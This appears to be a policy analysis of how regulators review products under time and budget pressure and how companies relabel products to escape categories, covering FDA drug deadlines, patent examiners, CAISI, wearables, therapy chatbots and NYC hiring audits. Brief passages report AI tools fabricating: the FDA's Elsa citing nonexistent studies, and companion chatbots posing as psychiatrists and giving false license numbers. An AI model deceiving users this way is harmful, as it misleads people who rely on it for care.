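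The FDA couldn't reproduce the numbers in Carpenter's study, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Carpenter rechecked the data and published corrected figures. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005 had a severe problem, compared with 5% of 226 other drugs. The original figures were 14% and 3%. Carpenter admitted omitting four or five black box warnings, but said the FDA's records were missing "a whole bunch" too.

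These percentages represent only about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference is 2 to 18 percentage points. If four of the 13 turned out to be mistakes, the remaining difference could easily be due to chance.

FDA official Douglas Throckmorton objected that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. Carpenter put only 28% in that group, so the two sides were probably using different definitions. The more serious problem is that drugs with doubtful evidence tend to take longer to review, so they would pile up near the deadline even if the deadline did no harm. CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety* reports that Janet Woodcock, then the agency's drug chief, said the FDA won't approve a drug before it is ready.

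*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020; Cato Institute) partly avoids this problem by looking at when in the year drugs were approved. A drug's due date depends on when its maker applied, but December comes at the same time for everyone. Regulators in the United States, the EU, Japan, China and South Korea gave 18.64% of their approvals in December, compared with the roughly 8% expected if approvals were spread evenly across the year. Drugs approved just before such informal deadlines had more reported hospitalizations, life-threatening incidents and deaths, even after the researchers adjusted for the type of disease and the year. The researchers think regulators were trying to finish pending applications before the deadlines.

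The official deadlines did not explain this effect, and they may have reduced the December rush. An FDA spokesperson quoted in *FDA rush to meet drug approval deadlines doubles adverse patient effects* (Becker's Hospital Review) said that from the 1980s until 1992, almost 40% of approvals came in December, and that approvals have been more spread out since. This is plausible because separate due dates give reviewers less reason to finish everything at the end of the year.

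### Patent examiners with less time

The evidence on patents is stronger. Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, studied about 9,000 examiners and 1.4 million applications filed from March 2001 and decided by July 2012. Each time the Patent Office promotes an examiner, it cuts the time allotted per application by roughly 10 to 15%. They compared each examiner's decisions before and after promotion, so differences between strict and lenient examiners don't distort the result. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical field.

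The hours below are for AI patents, one of the most complex fields, while the grant rates cover all fields.

| Pay grade | Hours per AI application | Rise in grant rate since GS-7, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | 2.8 |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | 6.4 |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | 10.2 |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | 13.5 |
| GS-13 with partial authority to sign decisions | 25.3 | 16.1 |
| GS-14 | 23.4 | 19.0 |

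With other statistical controls, the total rise is between 9 and 14 points. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that if every examiner had the same hours as a GS-7 examiner, the share of applications granted would fall from 68% to about 54%. On that estimate, about one in five patents is granted because the examiner was short of time.

The grant rate jumps at each promotion and then tends to fall as the examiner spends more years in the grade, which suggests that examiners don't just become more generous with experience. Lighter supervision doesn't seem to explain the whole rise either, because it formally starts only when examiners gain partial authority to sign, and by then the grant rate has already risen by 13.5 points. However, Frakes and Wasserman can't rule out that supervisors informally relax their oversight earlier.

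Examiners seem to cut the slowest work. An examiner often has to piece together several earlier publications to reject an invention as obvious. These rejections became a smaller share of the total after promotions. Examiners also found a smaller share of the earlier work cited in the patents they granted.

Nobody directly checked whether the extra patents were invalid. After four years, owners were 22 percentage points less likely to pay to renew patents that examiners granted at GS-14 than patents the same examiners granted at GS-7, which suggests the GS-14 patents were worth less. But later patents cited both groups about equally often. An examiner with plenty of time might also reject some good inventions.

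### What carries over to AI

Under US patent law, an examiner who can't give a reason for refusal has to grant the patent. A shortage of time therefore favors approval, as it does in the CFTC's review of event contracts. If an AI developer had to prove its product safe, rushed reviewers might refuse hastily instead. But FDA reviewers may have felt pressure to approve drugs even though the law lets the agency refuse them.

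The size of the patent effect is a poor guide to AI review, because patent examiners search documents while AI testers run experiments. Suppose testers have an 80% chance of finding a serious flaw in 200 hours, and their chance of finding it in the next hour stays the same until they find it. With only 100 hours, they have a 55% chance of finding it, which is low enough to make a ban better than review in the earlier model of 100 deployments.

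Shortening testers' access to a model cuts their testing time by a larger proportion, because setup takes just as long. If setup takes 10 days, reducing access from 30 days to 15 reduces testing time from 20 days to five, a loss of three-quarters. An agency can avoid some of this loss by building its tests before the model arrives.

### How much capacity regulators have

In April 2025, the FDA cut about 3,500 positions, more than one employee in six, according to the medical article *Innovative strategies for early detection of cardiotoxicity*. One drug information division lost between 75 and 90% of its staff. The US health department said the cuts would spare drug and device reviewers. But the FDA had already dismissed some device staff that February and then asked some of them to return, Reuters reported at the time. Reviewers may also have less time for reviews if they have to take over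 the work of colleagues who left.

CAISI, the US office that tests frontier models, is much smaller. The think tank IFP puts CAISI's funding for fiscal year 2026 at about $15 million, including part of a temporary loan. IFP assumes each employee costs $350,000, plus overheads, contractors and computing. At those rates, CAISI could afford about 33 people. If they did nothing else, they could do about half of the 67 staff-years of work in the earlier example of 24 frontier models a year.

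IFP estimates that a minimal version of CAISI would cost $26 million a year and a fully equipped one $84 million. The president requested $27 million for 2027. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Representative Jay Obernolte thinks the office probably needs close to $100 million. A House bill that would give the office a legal basis allows only $20 million.

The UK's AI Security Institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) puts CAISI's budget at one-eighth of the UK institute's, but counts only CAISI's regular $10 million. Both comparisons put the UK budget at roughly $80 million to $90 million.

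CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days in April 2026. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The office, whose name now includes "Super Intelligence", still had no permanent head in November.

On paper, CAISI has good access to models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release. But the June executive order sets a maximum of 30 days of access, so a developer may offer less.

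The European Commission has said its AI Office employs more than 125 people, but many of them work on research and industrial policy. The AI Act requires member states to report their authorities' funding and staff to the Commission every two years, though some had not yet chosen those authorities in May 2026.

### Fees

Charging applicants lets an agency's budget grow with its workload. KFF Health News reports that in 2008, company fees paid for about half of the $680 million the FDA planned to spend on new drug reviews.

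The timing of fees can push a review office to approve applications. Wasserman told the US Senate that the Patent Office's examination fees cover less than half of its examination costs. The office makes up the difference with fees for issuing and renewing patents, which it collects only if it grants the patent. Suppose an examination costs $5,000, the applicant pays $2,000 at the start, and a granted patent brings in another $4,000. The office then has to grant 75% of applications to cover its costs, regardless of their quality.

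*Decreasing the Patent Office's Incentives to Grant Invalid Patents* (Frakes and Wasserman, The Hamilton Project, 2017) proposes higher examination fees and no issuance fee. An AI regulator should likewise charge the same amount whether it approves or refuses. That removes the financial reward for each approval, but the agency could still depend on a few large companies. If six developers paid equally for an $84 million agency, each would provide $14 million. A developer that disliked a decision could threaten to delay its models or lobby for lower fees. The FDA renegotiates fees and performance targets with industry every five years, so companies regularly get a chance to ask for faster reviews. Funding part of the budget from taxes would make an agency less vulnerable to this pressure.

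Frakes and Wasserman also want to limit repeat applications, which could be even more useful for AI. If reviewers miss 20% of harmful products and each attempt is independent, a company that applies three times has a 49% chance of getting a harmful product approved. Reviewers who keep the file from earlier attempts would catch more harmful products than this, because they would know what to check.

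### Deadlines

A deadline protects applicants from endless delay, but somebody has to decide what happens to unfinished cases. Suppose reviewers finish 80 of 100 cases on time. Under the earlier assumptions, with 30% of products harmful, approving the other 20 by default produces a net loss of 32, while refusing them produces no gain or loss. If only 5% are harmful, approving them by default produces a net gain of 28.

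In practice, approval by default probably does worse than this, because the unfinished cases tend to be the difficult ones. It also rewards applicants for sending thousands of pages or answering questions slowly. Refusal by default instead lets an agency block a product without explaining why.

Many agencies pause the review deadline while they wait for an applicant to answer a question. This discourages applicants from stalling, but a busy reviewer can ask an unnecessary question to gain time. A legislature could instead require a senior official to sign a short, published extension for each late case. The official may sign them all automatically, but outsiders could at least count them.

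Agencies should also spread out their due dates. If all annual reviews of AI systems are due on December 31, staff will have the same reason to rush as the drug regulators did.

### Triage

Triage means giving most cases a quick look and saving full reviews for the risky ones. The Patent Office already gives examiners more than twice as long to review an AI patent application as one for a simple tool. But it gives its most senior examiners the least time, which is a mistake if they also get the hardest cases.

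Triage fails when dangerous products end up in the quick track. An agency can check for this by fully reviewing a random sample of quick-track products, but the sample has to be fairly large. If the agency reviews 50 and finds no problems, up to about 6% of the track could still be harmful, which is 120 products in a track of 2,000. To be reasonably confident that the share is below 1%, it would have to review about 300 and find no problems.

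### Outside reviewers

An agency can also accredit outside organizations to do some of the review work. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that AI safety claims rest on tests run by the companies themselves or by vendors they choose. A vendor that depends on a developer for its next contract has a reason to be lenient. Accreditation helps only if the agency checks the vendor's work and revokes accreditation when the work is poor.

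The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) suggests using federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess frontier models. The centers' government agreements restrict outside work, so they don't rely on developers for money. Federal officials would still make the final decision. The proposal also addresses a weakness in the June executive order, under which the director of the National Security Agency both sets and applies the test for covered models.

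This arrangement adds a step, and the centers may not have enough people who understand frontier models. The agency could also repeat the centers' work. The FDA has long let accredited firms review some 510(k) applications, but it repeated their reviews so often that it agreed with industry to try to stop doing so from fiscal year 2018.

According to Transformer, a draft congressional bill by Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan would require frontier developers to have a licensed auditor but wouldn't make them follow its recommendations. The bill would give the government more information about a model without giving anyone the power to stop it.

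### AI-assisted review

In June 2025, the FDA gave its staff an AI assistant called Elsa. One official had said that an earlier pilot tool cut three days of work to minutes. In July, employees told CNN that Elsa sometimes cited studies that didn't exist. Neither account measures whether reviewers made better decisions, and AI models have improved a great deal since.

Even a fairly accurate tool needs checking. If it summarizes a file in 200 statements and 2% are wrong, the summary contains four errors, and the reviewer doesn't know where they are. Checking all the statements, at five minutes each, takes about 17 hours. That is worthwhile if reading the file takes 60 hours, but a rushed reviewer will be tempted to skip the check.

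An agency could test such a tool on old applications whose outcomes it knows, after deliberately adding a few errors. It would give the tool to some reviewers but not others, then compare how many errors each group caught and how long the reviews took. An AI regulator should avoid relying on one developer's model to review that developer's products, because the model may have the same blind spots as the product.

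### Signs that a review track is failing

Outsiders can't watch reviewers work, but they can look for patterns in the results. None of these signs is proof by itself.

| Sign | How to check | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions bunch up before deadlines or holidays | Compare decision dates with due dates | Applicants send their last answers late |
| Approval rates rise with workload | Compare busy and quiet months for similar products | Busy months bring easier cases |
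| The backlog grows | Subtract decisions from new applications each month | A temporary surge |
| Results depend on the reviewer | Compare reviewers who receive cases at random | Chance, if each decides only a few |
| Quick or last-minute approvals cause more harm | Compare later recalls and accidents | Hard cases take longer, or doctors report some products more often |
| Reviewers raise fewer difficult objections | Count the reasons for refusals and requests for evidence | Applicants have learned what reviewers want |

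Bunching of decisions just before a deadline is the easiest sign of time pressure to measure. If an agency has 300 days to decide and spreads its decisions evenly, 10% will fall in the last 30 days. A much higher share is a reason to check whether products approved in those 30 days later caused more problems than those approved earlier. An agency that receives 100 applications a month and decides 90 will add 120 to its backlog in a year.

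These checks require agencies to publish the dates and outcomes of all applications, including refused and withdrawn ones. Readers can't tell from a list of approvals alone whether the approval rate is rising.

Frontier models are too few for most of these statistics, so outsiders need to know how long the testers had and what they found. Transformer reports that the Trump administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments in June 2026, and the Office of Senator Budd (2026) wrote to the White House about such reports that month. The halt seems to have been incomplete, since NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model from August. The developers' own documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable describe several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have reported its findings privately, but the public can't tell.

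## Detecting products relabeled to escape a category

A company can avoid a careful review by keeping its product out of the category that gets one. The cheapest way is often relabeling, which means changing the product's description without changing what it does.

Suppose a vendor in the EU sells software that tells call-centre supervisors which employees sound angry. If the vendor renames the anger score an "engagement score", it has relabeled the product, which is still illegal. If it deletes the score and reports only how long callers wait, the product no longer infers emotions, and a category rule should encourage that kind of redesign. A version that reports only that an employee is speaking loudly and quickly is harder to judge. It may be legal, because the EU ban doesn't cover software that merely observes a smile, but supervisors can still guess that the employee is angry.

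An official can test for relabeling by running the old and new versions on the same recordings of employees. If both versions rank the employees in nearly the same order, and supervisors treat the employees the same way under both, the company has probably changed only the label.

### Blood pressure as a wellness feature

In 2025, the fitness band maker WHOOP added a feature that estimates the wearer's blood pressure each morning from heart rate and blood flow during sleep. WHOOP didn't apply for FDA clearance. It relied on a 2016 law under which software that encourages a healthy lifestyle isn't a medical device, as long as it is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease.

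The FDA's *Warning Letter* (2025) rejected this argument in July. The agency considers a blood pressure estimate "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, whatever its maker calls it. It also cited WHOOP's promise of "medical-grade" insights, a gauge colored green, yellow and orange, and evidence that some people used the feature to monitor their hypertension. WHOOP's disclaimers didn't outweigh this evidence. The FDA worried that a falsely low reading could reassure someone who needs treatment, since hypertension often has no symptoms.

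WHOOP replied that the feature shows people how their bodies respond to daily life and doesn't diagnose anything, according to SGB Media's *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature*. In August 2025, Bloomberg's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* reported that the company had refused to switch the feature off. Some outsiders thought the FDA had gone too far. The lawyers Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger (2025), in *Blood Pressure Rising*, called its approach aggressive. The consultant Karow (2026), in *WHOOP, There It Is*, pointed out that by the same reasoning a bathroom scale would be a medical device, because doctors use weight to diagnose obesity. But Karow also found it damning that WHOOP sold the feature only in its top subscription tier, alongside features the FDA had cleared as medical.

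The FDA's revised *General Wellness* guidance (January 2026) allows a wearable to estimate blood pressure without device review if the estimate is solely for wellness. The product can't name a disease, use diagnostic thresholds, claim medical-grade accuracy or tell users to take clinical action. If its numbers look like clinical ones, the maker must have validated them. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* concludes that the guidance "somewhat expands" what can qualify as a general wellness product.

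WHOOP dropped the medical-grade claims. It also moved the boundaries on the dial so that the dial wouldn't seem to classify readings clinically, according to the trade publication Healthcare Dive. The FDA's *Closeout Letter* (June 2026) ended the dispute for the feature "as modified". A WHOOP spokesperson called the changes "purely visual" in Fierce Biotech's *FDA drops blood pressure device enforcement against Whoop*.

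If so, wearers get the same estimate as before, and a falsely low one could still reassure them. That is much closer to relabeling than to redesign, although the new dial might lead fewer people to treat a reading as a diagnosis. But the FDA knew what the feature did when it changed the category's boundary, so WHOOP didn't deceive it.

Most of the new conditions concern what a company tells its customers. A wellness product may suggest seeing a professional about an unusual reading, but it may not call the reading abnormal or name a medical condition. A company might therefore have to make its warnings vaguer to avoid review, which doesn't help a customer who has hypertension.

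### Therapy chatbots in US states

*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont as having bans by November 2026. These laws differ a lot. Tennessee's, as described in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), bans only presenting AI as a qualified mental health professional, so a company can comply by relabeling its product.

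Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* of August 2025 bars anyone from providing or advertising therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. It defines therapy broadly and by function, covering services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental health. But it exempts self-help materials that "do not purport to offer therapy", so the same app could be legal or illegal depending on what its maker claims.

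Ash, an app marketed as the "first AI designed for therapy", stopped accepting users in Illinois, according to Axios' *Illinois blocks AI from being your therapist* (2025). Another company, Earkick, stayed, according to Shastri's *People are talking to this AI startup's cartoon panda* (2025). Earkick had at first avoided calling its chatbot a therapist, but after users did, it adopted the word so that the app would show up in searches. In September 2025, it changed "empathetic AI counselor" on its website to "chatbot for self care". Some other companies left their apps unchanged while waiting for legal clarity.

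Earkick changed its description of its chatbot, and Shastri reports no change in how the chatbot talks to people. That doesn't prove evasion, because "self care" could be the more accurate name if, as the company's chief executive maintains, the chatbot never diagnosed anyone. A regulator would have to read its conversations to check whether the new description is accurate.

The law may also have driven out the more candid company, Ash, which told its Illinois users that the state had left unregulated chatbots "free to cause harm". Ash has an obvious interest in saying so, but many people use general chatbots like ChatGPT for therapy, and AEI's *Illinois Bans AI Therapy* finds it unclear how the ban applies to those chatbots. Participants in a workshop described in *Managing vulnerability* complained that developers use a similar loophole in device law by selling mental health chatbots as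 "wellness" tools.

Nevada's law is harder to escape by renaming a product. The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) bans misleading claims and separately bans any system that a developer has programmed specifically to provide the kind of care that mental health professionals provide. Its self-help exception protects advertisements and statements about self-help products, but doesn't mention programming. A chatbot trained to treat depression could therefore stay illegal under any name, while an equally capable general chatbot might be legal because it wasn't programmed specifically for that purpose.

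Neither state gives developers much reason to make a therapy chatbot safer. In a trial by a Dartmouth College team, people who used a chatbot called Therabot had meaningfully lower symptoms after eight weeks than people who didn't, with a person monitoring every conversation. Nicholas Jacobson, whose lab leads the research, told Shastri that Illinois offers no clear way to show that such an app is safe and effective. A company that gets no credit for improving its product has more reason to relabel it.

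Utah allows mental health chatbots and gives suppliers a legal defense if they file a safety policy. The defense rewards redesign, but Aldhalimi (2026) objects in *Governing AI for Mental Health* that developers can qualify for it with minimal input from clinicians.

### New York City's missing audits

New York City's Local Law 144 has applied to automated hiring tools since 2023. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains that employers must get an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and tell candidates about the tool. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions.

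Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits. The other 373 employers may have broken the law, not used tools that require an audit, or used them in a way that the rules exempt, for example by giving more weight to an interview. Employers don't have to explain why they haven't published an audit, so the compliance rate could be anywhere from under 5%, if all 391 used covered tools, to 100%, if only those 18 did.

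The New York State Comptroller later audited the city's enforcement. The auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the city had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors called enforcement "ineffective" and criticized how the city handled complaints. The city struggled most when employers disclosed nothing, according to the comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Applicants often don't know a tool has screened them, the announcement adds, so they can't complain about it.

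The 17 instances are better evidence of violations than the missing audits are, but they are only potential violations. They also don't show how many employers deliberately arranged their hiring to escape the law and how many had never heard of it.

### Drugs designed to escape a list

Drug regulators have long faced this problem. In April 2010, the UK banned mephedrone, a stimulant that people had been buying legally online. Sellers soon offered a replacement called NRG-1, which was supposedly a different chemical, naphyrone. The government banned naphyrone in July. When chemists tested products sold as NRG-1, they found that many contained drugs that were already illegal, which sellers had simply relabeled.

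Other sellers changed the chemical itself. The EU's drug agency counted 101 new substances in 2014, almost two a week, but these weren't necessarily safer than the drugs they replaced. An AI regulator should likewise check whether a change reduces the harm that lawmakers were worried about, since a company can completely rewrite its software and leave the harm unchanged.

Since 1986, US law has treated a chemical as a banned drug if its structure and effects are substantially similar to those of one already banned and the seller intends people to consume it. Sellers responded with labels such as "bath salts" and "not for human consumption". Prosecutors can bring charges despite the label, but they have to argue about similarity and about what the seller knew, often one case at a time.

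In 2016, the UK introduced a blanket ban on supplying substances that affect people's minds by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. That definition would have covered coffee and beer, so Parliament exempted caffeine, alcohol, nicotine, food and medicines. Two trials over laughing gas still collapsed in 2017 because of doubts about whether it counted as an exempt medicine. An appeal court later ruled that it didn't when people sold it for recreational use.

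The Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) found that the ban had largely ended the open sale of psychoactive substances, and that more than 300 shops had closed or stopped selling them. The share of people aged 16 to 24 in England and Wales who had used them in the past year fell from 2.6% to 1.2%. But street dealers took over much of the supply, problems persisted among homeless people, and new substances kept appearing. The review had no comparison group, so it couldn't show how much of the fall in use was due to the ban. Deaths linked to these drugs halved in 2017 but returned to their earlier level in 2018.

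A company that sells hiring software under its own name is similar to the shops because it has customers, premises and money to lose. Someone who anonymously shares a modified model online is more like a dealer, and a broader definition won't make that person easier to find.

### Gaming an individual review

Applicants still have an incentive to mislead under case-by-case review, because they describe the product to the reviewer. For example, they can ask for approval of a narrow use and expect customers to go beyond it. US law generally requires the FDA to judge a new device's purpose from the label its maker proposes. Several companies got stents cleared for bile ducts, and doctors then put many of them in arteries, a riskier use that would have needed much stronger evidence. An AI company could similarly ask for approval of a "note-taking assistant" that therapists' patients end up talking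 to.

Applicants can also choose a favorable comparison, as with predicates in 510(k) applications, or favorable data. New York City's law lets a hiring-tool audit leave out certain time periods if it discloses the omission, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). If a biased tool has a 30% chance of looking fair in any one quarter, and the quarters are independent, an employer that can choose among four quarters has a 76% chance of finding at least one in which the tool looks fair.

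Splitting a product into parts can also keep it out of a category. Suppose an employer ranks applicants with three AI tools, one for résumés, one for video interviews and one for personality tests, and gives each a third of the weight. No score outweighs any other, so the employer could argue that none of the tools falls under New York City's law, even though software makes the whole decision. A reviewer who saw the combined system would probably disagree. A regulator can prevent this by reviewing tools that feed into the same decision as a single system.

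### Methods of detection

| Method | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Definition by function | A product with a new name and the same effect | Covers harmless products too |
| Marketing and sales material | What the company expects customers to do | Careful companies clean it up |
| Evidence of actual use | Uses that the company disclaims | A few users may not be typical |
| Random audits | Relabeling that nobody has complained about | Takes staff time |
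| Duty to register exemptions | Who claims to be outside the category, and why | Misses companies that don't register |
| Anti-avoidance clause | Splitting and other tricks that the drafters didn't foresee | Hard to predict, and motives are hard to prove |

For medical devices, the FDA can infer a product's purpose from the maker's statements and from how it designs and distributes the product. For AI, similar evidence includes search advertisements, app store categories, training material for sales staff and old versions of web pages. Karow notes that WHOOP's original wording is no longer on its site, so a regulator should save copies of pages before it sends a warning.

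Evidence of how people use a product is more persuasive with numbers. Karow criticized the FDA for citing people who monitored their hypertension with WHOOP without saying how many there were. A survey of randomly chosen users could supply that number. If 40 of 200 used the feature this way, the true share would probably be between 15% and 26%, too large to dismiss as a few people ignoring the instructions.

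Officials can also pose as customers. According to Lopopolo (2026), in *U.S. states are all over the map*, a Pennsylvania investigator posing as a patient talked to a Character.AI chatbot that presented itself as a psychiatrist and gave an invalid license number. The state then sued under its existing medical licensing law. White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*, recounts that Spotlight PA reporters ran a similar test on 10 popular companion chatbots, and five gave false license numbers. The reporters picked or created doctor characters and prompted them for the numbers, so the test shows that some of these chatbots will give false numbers when prompted, but not how often ordinary users encounter this.

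A duty to register exemptions would have made the New York City results much easier to interpret. Each of the 373 employers without a published audit would have had to state that it used no tool or that its tool wasn't covered, as EU suppliers must when they assess themselves under Article 6(3). Officials could then check a sample of these statements, and it is easier to prove that a statement is false than to prove why an employer published no audit.

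Anti-avoidance clauses are common in financial law. For example, Americans may not split up cash deposits to stay under the $10,000 level at which banks must report them. Similarly, under the EU AI Act, suppliers can be fined for misclassifying a system as not high-risk to avoid the rules. But a company may also make its product safer in order to escape a category. Penalizing the motive alone would deter the changes lawmakers want, so officials should also have to show that the harm remains.

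### When relabeling pays

A company that cares only about money will relabel its product if the gain exceeds the fine it can expect:

G > a × d × F

Relabeling a product is unprofitable on average if the expected fine exceeds the gain. The expected fine is the share of products that officials audit, multiplied by the chance that an audit detects relabeling and by the size of the fine. If relabeling is worth €1 million, an audit detects it 80% of the time and the fine is €15 million, officials need to audit more than 8.3% of products, because 1 ÷ (0.8 × 15) = 0.083. They also have to choose the products at random, or companies will work out which ones are safe from audit.

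With 2,000 products registered as exempt, that is 167 audits a year. If each audit requires 18 hours of reading documents, the work takes less than two staff-years. If officials have to test the software and each audit requires 100 hours, it takes about nine staff-years.

The result depends heavily on the detection rate. In New York City, enforcement staff found one problem where state auditors found 17, a detection rate of about 6% if the auditors were right. At that rate, the expected fine would be less than €1 million even if officials audited every product, so improving the audits would do more good than adding more of them.

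The size of the fine matters just as much. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, and if the typical fine were €1.5 million, they would have to audit 83% of products to deter relabeling. Illinois can charge up to $10,000 per violation, but its Act doesn't specify whether a violation is a product, a user or a conversation. A single $10,000 fine per product would barely deter a company that stands to gain $1 million. If each user counts as a violation, and audits reach 10% of products and detect relabeling 80% of the time, the company would lose money on average once it had more than 1,250 users in the state.

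Auditors will also accuse some honest companies. If 5% of the 2,000 products are relabeled and auditors wrongly suspect 5% of the legitimate products they check, the 167 audits will catch about seven relabeled products and wrongly flag eight legitimate ones. Officials therefore need to review each case again before they fine anyone.

### What broad definitions cost

A definition by function makes relabeling harder, but it also covers products nobody meant to ban. The Illinois definition of therapy, read literally, includes any service that improves someone's mental health, such as a meditation course. The state relies on the self-help exception to exclude these products, but companies can relabel other products to use the same exception. Aldhalimi adds that the law makes no exception for tools the FDA has approved, so it treats a vetted medical device as no less risky than an unvetted chatbot.

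Suppose 50 of 1,000 wellness apps are relabeled therapy chatbots. As in the earlier model, each chatbot does 10 units of harm, and each of the other apps brings 2 units of benefit. A broad definition catches 45 of the chatbots but also 95 other apps. It prevents 450 units of harm and loses 190 units of benefit, for a net gain of 260. A narrower definition catches only 30 of the chatbots and about 10 other apps, for a net gain of about 280. The narrower definition is slightly better, though it misses four times as many chatbots. If each chatbot did 20 units of harm, the broad definition would be clearly better.

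Lawmakers can reduce the losses from a broad definition by giving harmless products an easy way to leave the category. If each of the 95 harmless apps could leave by filing evidence, at a loss of 0.2 units each, the broad definition would have a net gain of about 430. But some of the chatbots would file too, and if officials wrongly let out 15 of the 45, the net gain would fall to about 280, no better than under the narrow definition.
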